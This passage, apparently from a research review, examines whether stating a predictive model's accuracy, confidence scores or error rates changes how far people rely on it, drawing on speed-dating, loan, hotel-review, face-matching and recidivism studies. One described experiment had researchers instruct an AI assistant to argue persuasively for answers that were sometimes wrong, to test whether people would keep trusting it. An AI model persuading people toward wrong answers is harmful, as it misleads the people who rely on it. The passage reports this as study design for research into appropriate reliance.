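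For this reason some researchers want a confidence figure with each prediction. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, argues that appropriate reliance requires well-calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. It also favours explanations that show where and why the system might fail. Risk scores already give some indication of confidence, but a single predictive value for everybody with a COMPAS score of 5 or more hides the difference between a 5 and a 10.

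On this view, it is also wrong to always follow the more accurate party. When a user accepts everything a system suggests because it is more accurate, Raees and Papangelis count that as compliance, not appropriate reliance. The caseworker who always sided with the model got 70 cases out of 100 right. If she had known in which of their 30 disagreements she was right, she would have got 81. But following a model only some of the time is not safer in itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if a model is right two thirds of the time and a user follows it two thirds of the time, she could be right in every case or in only a third, depending on which predictions she rejects.

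Users also need to know their own accuracy. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) apply the Dunning-Kruger effect, a tendency for people to overestimate their own competence, to decisions made with AI. A caseworker who is right 62% of the time but believes she is right 75% of the time will see a stated accuracy of 70% as a reason to ignore the model. Feedback could correct her estimate, but people who work in criminal justice rarely get it, least of all about defendants they have detained.

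A last worry is that true figures can make a model seem more trustworthy than it is. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, which sounds impressive unless one knows that predicting a pass for everyone would be 94.8% accurate. This is an objection to reporting accuracy without a baseline more than to reporting figures in general. Error rates by group would have exposed the problem, because the model wrongly predicts failure for every Black man who would have passed.

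### What the views disagree about

A designer could print every one of these figures, and Mitchell and colleagues and Trevethan ask for most of them. Much of the disagreement is about what people do with the figures once they have them, which researchers can test:

1. Does a stated accuracy change how far people follow a model? If it doesn't, stating it is neither useful nor dangerous.
2. Do people follow a model as often as its accuracy warrants? The simple rule helps only those who apply it.
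3. What changes when error rates appear beside accuracy? Advocates of error rates expect users to treat Models A and B differently.
4. Which equality between groups do people call fair? Long and Hellman disagree, and the public may not share either opinion.
5. Can users act on a false positive rate, or do they mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong?
6. Can correct performance figures make an unfair model look fair?
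7. What do courts tell judges about risk scores, and does it change their decisions?

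## Does a stated accuracy change how far people follow a model?

In most experiments, stating a model's accuracy only modestly changes how often people follow it. The effect is largest when the stated accuracy is high and people have not yet seen how the model performs. The main evidence comes from three speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, which later studies build on.

### One sentence about accuracy

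Yin and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each of them to predict whether the speed daters in 40 real encounters wanted to see their dates again, first alone and then with a model's prediction. For each encounter, participants read basic facts about the speed dater and the date, such as their ages and races. They also saw how the speed dater had divided 100 points among six qualities, such as sincerity and intelligence, and had rated the date on each. The speed daters had recorded their decisions at the time, so the researchers knew the right answers.

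Some participants read in the instructions that the researchers had tested the model on a large dataset and that "the model's predictions were correct on x% of the speed dating participants", where x was 60, 70, 90 or 95. The figure also appeared beside every prediction. Other participants read nothing about accuracy.

Every group saw the same 40 encounters with the same 40 predictions, so any difference between the groups must come from the sentence about accuracy. Different predictions would have made the results hard to interpret, because people agree more often with a better model even if they ignore it, since both are often right. The sentence was true for every group because Yin and colleagues had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other speed daters, and they used encounters on which all four models gave the same answers.

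In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 20 encounters without learning whether any answer was right. A screen then showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%, and they judged the other 20. The researchers measured the effect of the stated accuracy with eta squared (η²), the share of the variation among participants associated with the figure they read. For the switch fraction, η² was 0.061 before the feedback and 0.014 after it. The table gives η² as a percentage for all three measures.

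| Variation that stated accuracy accounts for | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant but not large. Even before the feedback, the stated accuracy explained only 6% of the variation in how often people switched.

The effect also came almost entirely from the high figures. Before the feedback, people who read 90% or 95% followed the model more than everyone else, switching to its predictions more often even though everyone saw the same ones. People who read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as people who read no figure. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS is about 65% accurate, which is in the range that made no difference. If the result carried over to courts, telling a judge that figure would have much the same effect as telling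 them nothing.

The speed-dating result may not carry over to other settings. Predicting speed-dating outcomes needs no expertise, and a wrong answer cost participants at most ten cents. Half of them earned ten cents for each correct final answer and half earned a flat fee, and the two groups followed the model equally often. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's, might change the result. They also describe a study by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, who showed people pairs of made-up models for predicting recidivism and asked which they preferred. People paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. This is evidence that accuracy matters to people choosing a recidivism model, but the study did not measure how often they would follow the model's predictions.

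### Stated against observed accuracy

In the first experiment, everyone saw an observed accuracy of 80%. In the second, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 encounters. Before getting feedback on those encounters, people who read 90% followed the model more than people who read 60%, as in the first experiment. After the feedback, they still did if the model had been right every time, but the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference if it had been right only 55% of the time.

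Yin and colleagues could not directly compare participants who had observed different accuracies, because those participants had judged different encounters. Their third experiment, with 1,042 people, solved this problem by showing everyone the same 20 predictions, 80% of them correct, in the second half. The stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the observed accuracy on the first 20 encounters was 55%, 80% or 100%. People who had seen the model do better in the first half followed it more in the second, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

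Stated accuracy still mattered in the third experiment, even for people who had seen the model get only 55% right. This seems to contradict the second experiment. Yin and colleagues suspect the results differed because the two stated accuracies were 40 percentage points apart in the third experiment and 30 in the second. The safest reading is that a poor record makes the effect of stated accuracy so small that an experiment of this size may or may not detect it.

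People gave a lot of weight to the model's record on 20 cases. A model that is right 80% of the time gets 13 or fewer of 20 right about 9% of the time, so a short trial can easily make a good model look mediocre. Suppose a model got 450 of 500 test cases right and then 16 of 20 new ones. If the new cases are like the old ones, the best estimate of its accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.6%, and users have little reason to change their behaviour. But a user may have good reason to suspect that the new cases are different. A model that is 90% accurate on such cases would be extremely unlikely to get only 11 of 20 right. Yin and colleagues therefore think it is probably good for people to pay attention to what they observe when test data may not resemble real use. They also want designers to explain how uncertain a record of a few cases is.

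Other research also finds that observed accuracy matters a great deal, even when nobody states a figure. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again after seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation that highlighted four words in each tweet, either the words that had decided the classifier's answer or words chosen at random.

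Accuracy affected self-reported trust more than explanations did. Without explanations, the average trust score was 3.0 for the best classifier, 2.6 for the middling one and 2.0 for the worst. Explanations never raised the score, and random highlights lowered it to 2.2 for the middling classifier. People could judge the classifiers without being told the correct answers because they could read the tweets themselves.

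People's behaviour matched their reported trust less consistently. With the best classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no explanation. But they switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in only 6% of the possible cases, compared with 36% when they saw the words that had decided its answer. These percentages rest on few cases, because a classifier that is right 97% of the time makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets. Papenmeier and colleagues also call their behavioural measure ambiguous.

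The stakes were more realistic in a field study of 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave them a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers' trust in the tool and willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. This part of the study was not randomised, so drivers who already trusted the tool may have judged its estimates more kindly. Accuracy was also partly a matter of good fortune, because the researchers' hypotheses grouped drivers who earned more than the estimate with those who earned the expected amount, although an estimate that is too low is just as wrong as one that is too high.

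The researchers also varied how the tool presented its estimates. Showing a range, from a bad week to a good one, raised trust, although they had expected it to lower trust by making errors more visible. Users who see a range know in advance that the estimate will often be somewhat off, so they may not see a disappointing week as a failure of the tool.

### How people update

Yin and colleagues considered three rules people might have used once they learned the model's record. People might follow the model more if its observed accuracy was higher than its stated accuracy, if its stated accuracy was higher than their own accuracy, or if its observed accuracy was higher than their own.

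The first rule does not fit the data. In the first experiment, some people read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Under this rule, they should have followed it less, but people in all ten groups agreed with the model more often after the feedback.

To separate the other two rules, the researchers looked at 176 people who had done better than the model's stated accuracy but worse than its observed accuracy. For example, someone might have read that the model was 60% accurate, got 70% right alone and then learned that the model had got 80%. Under the second rule this person should follow the model less, and under the third more. On average these people followed it more, and their switch fractions rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, although the rise was not statistically significant among the 30 who had read that the model was 70% accurate.

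The third rule fits best, with one exception. Some people in the second experiment read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it get 55% right and got even fewer right themselves. They had reason to follow the model more but did not. A large gap between stated and observed accuracy may make people doubt the model even when it is better than they are.

People who use the third rule compare themselves with the model, as advocates of stating accuracy want them to. In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well as the model in the first half, so almost everyone had reason to follow it more. Yin and colleagues suggest encouraging this comparison by having people make some predictions on their own before they use a model, then showing them how they did.

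This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiments. Yin and colleagues call it exploratory, and they did not assign people to levels of skill. Everyone also received the feedback, so the increase between the two halves could partly reflect practice or fatigue.

### Adding a confidence score to each prediction

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested the effect of showing people a confidence score with each prediction as well as a stated accuracy. They ran the speed-dating task again with 1,224 people. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy in the first half was 55% or 95%. Confidence scores were between 50% and 80% for some people and between 80% and 100% for others.

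After each case, participants also estimated the chance that the model's prediction was correct. This gave the researchers a measure of belief, in addition to the switch fraction, the agreement fraction and self-reported trust. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These are the effects in the second half, after people had seen the model's record:

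| Measure | High against low confidence | Stated accuracy, 90% against 60% | Observed accuracy, 95% against 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10, possibly zero | 0.77 |

Confidence scores changed what people believed about the predictions but did not reliably affect whether people followed them. Accuracy affected both, and observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour. The pattern was similar before the feedback. In the groups whose model was right 55% of the time, high confidence scores raised people's estimates of the model's correctness by about seven percentage points, and the higher stated accuracy raised them by about three. Only the higher stated accuracy clearly made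 people switch more often, by 5.5 percentage points.

Stated and observed accuracy also interacted, as they had in 2019. After the feedback, a high stated accuracy made people follow the model more, but only if its observed accuracy was high too.

Rechkemmer and Yin offer several explanations for the weak effect of confidence. People may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own guess. They may need a certain level of belief before they change an answer, so a rise of a few points would make no difference. The effect on belief may also be exaggerated, because participants rated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score they had just seen, and may have anchored on it.

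The experiment compared participants who saw only low confidence scores with participants who saw only high ones, so it did not test the main argument for showing these scores, which is that they help users choose which predictions to follow. Someone whose scores all lie between 80% and 100% has little reason to treat one prediction differently from another. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment in which people did follow a model more on its more confident predictions. Accuracy may therefore affect how much people rely on a model overall, while confidence may help them choose between cases.

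Stated accuracy also had a smaller effect here than in 2019. Before the feedback, its effect on the switch fraction was 0.17 in the groups whose model was right 55% of the time. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation among participants, compared with 6% in the first 2019 experiment. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the earlier experiment had five conditions and this one had two, but confidence scores may have drawn some attention away from the stated accuracy.

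### Accuracy statements that changed little

In some experiments a stated accuracy had no detectable effect. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, studied hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. After a short tutorial, people classified about 60% of the reviews correctly, while a simple model got 86% right. In one experiment, 480 people received different amounts of help from the model. Two of the groups saw its predictions, highlighted words and a list of guidelines, and one of these also read that the model "has an accuracy of approximately 86%". The group that read this statement did not trust the predictions significantly more than the other group, and was not significantly more accurate.

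There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, each group had only 80 people, and a comparison of that size has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.45 or more on Cohen's scale. Most effects of stated accuracy in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment were less than half as large. Second, the tutorial had already shown participants ten reviews with the model's prediction and the right answer, and the model happened to be right on all ten. A stated accuracy of 86% therefore gave them little reason to follow the model more.

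The closest recent test of Yin and colleagues' question concerns face matching, as when a border guard compares a traveller with a passport photo. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 participants, nearly all in Germany, pairs of faces and asked whether both photos were of the same person. In three of the four blocks, participants also saw a prediction from face-recognition software. They believed the predictions came from three different algorithms, with accuracies of 95%, 70% and "unknown", but all the predictions came from the same software, which was right about 93% of the time.

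The labels did not significantly change how many pairs people got right overall, but a difference appeared when the researchers separated the software's correct predictions from its wrong ones. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who was right when the software was wrong must have overruled it. The researchers estimated that a typical participant accepted about 95% of the correct predictions under the 95% label and about 94% under the 70% label. For wrong predictions, the figures were about 27% under the 95% label, about 21% under the 70% label and about 20% when the accuracy was unknown. A high stated accuracy therefore made people slightly more willing to accept the software's predictions, including wrong ones.

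These differences are statistically significant but rest on very few cases. The software made 14 mistakes in 192 pairs, so each participant saw only three or four mistakes under each label. Participants also needed the software much less than Yin and colleagues' participants needed their model. By the same estimates, a typical participant was right about 92% of the time without help, about as often as the software, and so had little reason to consult its stated accuracy.

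### Accuracy figures for language models

Most research on reliance concerns older systems that sort cases into categories, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT differ because they answer in fluent prose and can argue for their answers.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether stating a language model's accuracy changes how far people follow its answers. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw guesses made by OpenAI's GPT-4 and could switch to them, but they did not converse with the model. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the model's guesses were right 20%,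 40% or 60% of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The researchers told participants the model's accuracy in half the conditions.

Disclosing the accuracy made people rely much less on the advisors that were right 20% or 40% of the time, but made no difference for the advisor that was right 60% of the time. People who weren't told the accuracy of the 20% advisor followed it so often that they did worse than they had done alone, and disclosing the accuracy prevented this.

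The researchers then asked people how good they expected the AI to be. People who had not been told the accuracy expected more than the two weaker advisors could deliver, but roughly what the best advisor delivered. Stating the accuracy changed behaviour only when it differed from what people expected. This may also explain why stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no more effect than giving no figure in the speed-dating experiment. People who saw no figure may have assumed that the model was about that good.

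If this explanation is right, the effect of a stated accuracy depends on what people already think of AI, which has probably changed since 2019. Someone who expects a system to be nearly perfect will learn little from a figure of 95% but a good deal from one of 70%. However, each advisor in the experiment came with its own five transcripts, and people did worse than chance on the weakest advisor's transcripts even before they saw its guesses. The comparison between disclosing and hiding a given advisor's accuracy is still sound, but comparisons between advisors are less so.

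In conversation, people have high expectations of AI assistants and are slow to lower them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and let them discuss five with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to test how far people still followed it. They did not tell participants how accurate the assistant was.

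When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the two were about equally persuasive, at 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes.

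Jones and colleagues used questions chosen to be hard, and people got only 47% of them right in a preliminary test. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with tweets, by contrast, people recognised a bad classifier unaided. People who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one cannot observe an assistant's accuracy unless someone gives them the answers. A stated accuracy should be most useful to them, since it is then their only information about the assistant's record.

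Researchers have hardly tested whether stating a conversational assistant's accuracy changes how far people follow it. According to Jones and colleagues, no previous study of how language models persuade people had systematically varied either stated or observed accuracy. Studies of how to make people more careful with these models have mostly tried other methods. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), for example, reports an experiment with 400 people that compares a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages and advice that leaves the answer implicit. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites studies in which assistants expressed uncertainty in words, which helped users in some cases but not in others.

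A single accuracy figure is also harder to give for an assistant than for a recidivism model. A recidivism model makes one kind of prediction about one kind of person, so its developers can test it on similar past cases. An assistant answers whatever people ask, and its accuracy on physics questions is weak evidence of how accurate its medical advice is. A false positive rate is even harder to give, because it only makes sense for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a mole is cancerous or a review is fake. For narrow uses like these, developers could give users the same error rates for a language model as for other predictive systems, but the studies described here that used language models did not test this.

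## Do people follow a model as often as its accuracy warrants?

People who work with a predictive model are often less accurate than they could be. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the model was the better of the two, people would have done better by accepting all its predictions. This can be true even when the model is often wrong, as a short calculation shows.

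### What an accuracy of 75% warrants

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 loan applicants will repay, and 75 of its predictions are correct. A loan officer who knows nothing else about the applicants gets 75 right if she accepts every prediction. She might instead think she should follow a 75% accurate model 75% of the time. If she reverses 25 predictions at random, she keeps about 56 correct predictions and fixes about six wrong ones, so she gets only 62 or 63 right. She does worse because each reversal is three times as likely to spoil a correct prediction as to fix a wrong one.

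Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give the general formula for yes-or-no decisions by someone who can't tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones:

final accuracy = share followed × model's accuracy + share overridden × (1 − model's accuracy)

If the model is better than a coin toss, final accuracy rises steadily with the share followed, so the best share is 100%.

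Someone who can spot some of a model's mistakes may do better than the model, but only by overriding it sparingly. A model that is right 90% of the time makes ten mistakes in 100 cases. A person who overrides it 20 times and corrects all ten mistakes also changes ten correct predictions to wrong ones, and so is right 90% of the time. Anyone who overrides it more than 20 times will do worse than the model, even if they correct all ten mistakes.

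Most users know something about the case in front of them, but they can't know in advance which of the model's predictions are right. They therefore can't meet the standard definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They can instead compare their chances of being right with the model's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives the rule that users should switch to the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is higher than its accuracy.

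Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the 75% accurate model and is 60% sure of her own answer. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the chance that she is right and the model is wrong is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. The chance that the model is right and she is wrong is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. The model is therefore twice as likely to be right, so she should switch. If she is 90% sure, the two chances are 22.5% and 7.5%, and she should keep her answer.

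General experience can't justify 90% confidence if the officer's record is worse than the model's, but knowledge of the particular case sometimes can. For instance, she may know that the applicant lost his job last week, while the model has only last year's income. The rule also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that the model is about as accurate on this case as on others. If its "will repay" predictions are right more often than its "will default" predictions, she needs to know the predictive value of each.

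A worker may also ignore a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Barriers to AI Adoption* sets out a theory in which an evaluator can see how often the worker relies on AI and marks her down for it. If avoiding the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy to her, she will keep her own answer whenever she is at least 65% sure of it, even though the model is right 75% of the time. Her employer would think she underestimates the model, when she is only protecting her reputation.

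### Explaining the figure

People may follow a model too little because they don't understand what its accuracy means. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) took up this idea in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* because, in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating data, people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it in only about 80% of cases. If the model had been 95% accurate on those cases, anyone who agreed with it that rarely could have got at most 85% right.

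He and colleagues had 281 people judge ten loan applications from twelve facts, such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants accepted or rejected each application, saw a system's prediction and then decided again, earning £0.10 for each correct final decision. One group saw only the prediction. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the figure with an analogy that likened the system's accuracy to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid. The system was right on seven of the ten applications.

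Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. Self-reported trust didn't change either. Final accuracy was 54% for people who saw only the prediction, 55% for those who also read the figure, and 48% for those who read an analogy, a significant drop. He and colleagues suspect that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, but not that they could be wrong too.

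People who knew the subject of their analogy well said they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more appropriately. This is the study's evidence that understanding the figure isn't enough, and it is limited because the researchers asked people how well they understood instead of testing them. Some people may not have needed help. Of the 57 who commented unfavourably on the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself.

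In a follow-up, 248 other people each judged three sets of four applications, with a different analogy for each set. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but followed the system about equally often with either analogy, so the choice of analogy seems not to matter. Everyone read analogies, so the follow-up could not show whether an analogy is better than none.

The accuracy figure changed nothing in the main experiment, which is not very surprising. Yin and colleagues had found no effect at 60% or 70%, and He and colleagues chose 75% so that the figure alone would not push people to accept everything. He and colleagues found that explaining a middling accuracy doesn't help, which leaves open whether explaining a high one would.

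### Overrating one's own skill

He and colleagues think the real problem was that people overrated their own skill at judging loans. In a pilot without the system, 20 people got 43% of the applications right, which is worse than chance because the researchers had deliberately included applications that mislead people. Participants in the main experiment got 52% right with the system's help, and would have got 70% by accepting all its predictions. Anyone who knew how badly they judged loans alone would have had good reason to accept them all.

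The researchers never asked participants how well they thought they were doing, so this explanation is an inference. A separate experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju on the Dunning-Kruger effect provides better evidence. Among its 249 participants, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted, according to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). The same article cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people relied on AI more sensibly when their confidence matched their ability.

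People also followed an AI less often than its accuracy warranted in an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they got only 50% of the answers right after seeing its answers, up from 37% alone. That is a third of the improvement they would have made by always following it. The sample was very small, about 27 people judging by the reported statistics.

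Overconfidence can't fully explain the results of the loan experiment, though. It would explain why people rejected good advice, but that accounted for only 49% of their mistakes. In the other 51%, they agreed with the system when it was wrong. Their final answers matched the system's in about 70% of cases. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who agreed that often but couldn't tell when the system was right would have scored about 58%, while participants scored 52%. They followed the system too rarely and also overruled it in the wrong cases.

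### Distorted percentages

People may also understand a percentage perfectly well and still give it the wrong weight. Psychologists have long known that in choices between gambles, people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Plotted against the true probability, the weight people give it makes a curve shaped like a backwards S, above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1992 with this formula, where p is the true probability:

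weight = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and as γ falls towards about 0.3, the curve bends more. For gambles that could win money, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61. For an 80% chance, p^γ is 0.873 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.375. Their sum, 1.248, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.437, and dividing 0.873 by 1.437 gives a weight of 0.61. An 80% chance counts as if it were 61%, while a 20% chance counts as if it were 26%.

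People may treat a model's stated accuracy the way they treat the odds of a gamble. If they do, they will give too little weight to high accuracies and too much to low ones.

Under the cutoff rule, such a distortion would affect only some decisions. If an accuracy of 80% feels like 61%, a person who is 55% sure of her own answer will still switch to the model's, as she should, but a person who is 70% sure will wrongly keep hers. At low accuracies, people would instead follow poor models too often.

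The curve is also a reason to expect wording to matter. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, "80% correct" counts as a 61% chance of being right. If people weight the chance of error the same way, "20% incorrect" counts as a 26% chance of being wrong, which leaves 74% for being right. The same model would then seem better when described as "20% incorrect".

All this extrapolates from gambles, and it may not hold for advice from a model. A judge reading a risk score has no stake to win and no payoff to multiply by the odds. *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) offers some support from another setting. It applies the same theory to software that offers suggestions or corrects what users type, and reports evidence that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance.

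People may not do anything like this arithmetic. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Their answers were better described by rules that treat the recommendation as evidence in one direction, without an exact strength, than by a careful weighing of probabilities. People also differed in the rules they seemed to follow. On average, participants already estimated the AI's accuracy roughly correctly. Telling such people the figure may therefore change little, because the problem is how they use it.

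### Who follows wrong advice

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, looked mainly at people who accept bad advice, whereas research on overconfidence concerns people who reject good advice. They asked 175 adults to identify the animal in a photograph as one of two similar species, such as a leopard or a jaguar, and to judge which of two pictured crowds was larger. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a recommendation from a real image-recognition model.

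| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a recommendation | 59% | 72% |
| Right after a correct recommendation | 91% | 90% |
| Right after a wrong recommendation | 22% | 35% |

People followed wrong recommendations 78% of the time on animals and 65% of the time on crowds, including on questions that most people got right unaided. They had some sense of when the model was wrong, since they rejected 29% of its wrong recommendations but only 10% of its correct ones.

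Suresh and colleagues also tested participants' knowledge of mathematics, logic and machine learning. All groups did about equally well on the tasks without help, and all often followed wrong recommendations. The 19 people who scored high on both mathematics and machine learning followed them least often. Among people with a middling knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics and logic resisted wrong recommendations better than those who weren't, at least when they had to watch videos about the model first. Participants' ratings of their own expertise were a poor guide to their knowledge. More people with low scores in machine learning called themselves experts than people with medium or high scores, though the low-scoring group was also the largest.

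The videos described the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that type of question and its output for the current picture. Participants who watched them followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The stated accuracies ranged from 72% to 93%, but people who watched the accuracy video did not follow the model more often when the figure was higher. Some participants chose which videos to watch, so those who watched more may already have been more inclined to trust the model.

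Some of this trust was reasonable. The researchers picked the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong, although the models were right at least 72% of the time on ordinary pictures. On these questions, the recommendations lowered participants' overall accuracy from 59% to about 56% for animals and from 72% to about 63% for crowds. If the models had been right 80% of the time and people had responded the same way, participants' accuracy would have risen to about 77% for animals and 79% for crowds. Someone who believed the stated accuracy and got no feedback was right to follow the model most of the time. The experiment shows that people are bad at catching a model's mistakes, but not that they follow models too often in ordinary use.

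### More reliance or better reliance

A person can lose accuracy by following a model at the wrong rate or by following it on the wrong cases, and these problems have different remedies. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses the two. Under that definition, researchers can conclude that the same person relied on a model too little, because she did worse with it than the model does alone, and too much, because most of her mistakes came from accepting its wrong predictions.

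Guo and colleagues measure reliance by the switch fraction, which counts only cases where the person and the model disagree. They compare the person's score with two benchmarks. The first is the score of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. The second is the score she would get if she had to follow the model exactly as often as the person did. The gap between the two benchmarks is the loss from relying on the model too much or too little. The gap between the second benchmark and the person's score is the loss from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

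Suppose the caseworker who is right 62 times in 100 uses a model that is right 70 times, and they disagree in 30 cases. Of these, 18 are easier cases, where the model is right 16 times, and 12 are harder cases, where it is right only three times. If she can tell easy cases from hard ones, she should follow the model in the 18 easier cases and overrule it in the 12 harder ones, which would give her 76 right answers in 100.

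| How often she follows the model | Right answers | Best possible at that rate | Lost through the rate | Lost through choosing the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 disagreements of 30, at random | 64.4 | 69 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 18 of 30, at random | 66.8 | 76 | 0 | 9.2 |
| All 30 | 70 | 70 | 6 | 0 |

A caseworker who follows the model at the ideal rate, but picks at random which cases to follow it on, gets fewer cases right than one who always follows it. The caseworker in the top row would do better if she trusted the model more, but to reach 76 she would also have to learn which cases are hard for the model. She can't learn that from a single accuracy figure, because it is the same for every case.

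Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people pick out fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was much better at the task than they were. Every group of participants did worse than they would have by always following the model. People who were told the model's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who were shown the words that had influenced its answer. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people tell when the model was more likely to be right than they were. This is puzzling because the figure was the same for every review, but it may have led people to override the model only on reviews they felt sure about.

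In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school entrance test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed it somewhat too often, but nearly all their lost accuracy came from following it on the wrong questions. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, advice from a risk model improved people's estimates of how likely a defendant was to be re-arrested, but their yes-or-no predictions were about as good as without it.

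Mishra and colleagues (2026) make the same separation, and their results suggest that it is much easier to get people to follow a model more often than to help them judge when to follow it. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate conclusions the AI reached from each source. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these conclusions matched, so a match was no reason to trust it more. Participants followed the AI more when they saw a match, but did not follow it less when they saw a conflict.

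Written explanations in the same experiment made people more accurate, but by making them follow the AI more in general. When an AI is right 75% of the time, Schoeffer and colleagues' formula predicts this gain even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. A researcher who reported only the rise in accuracy might conclude that explanations had taught people when to trust the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised reliance largely on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

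## What changes when error rates are shown beside accuracy

People who favour reporting error rates expect users to judge some equally accurate models very differently. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, could both be 70% accurate, but A has false positive and false negative rates of 30%, while B has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 60%.

How much the extra figures add depends on the model. Accuracy is an average of a model's success with the two kinds of people, weighted by how common each kind is:

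accuracy = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

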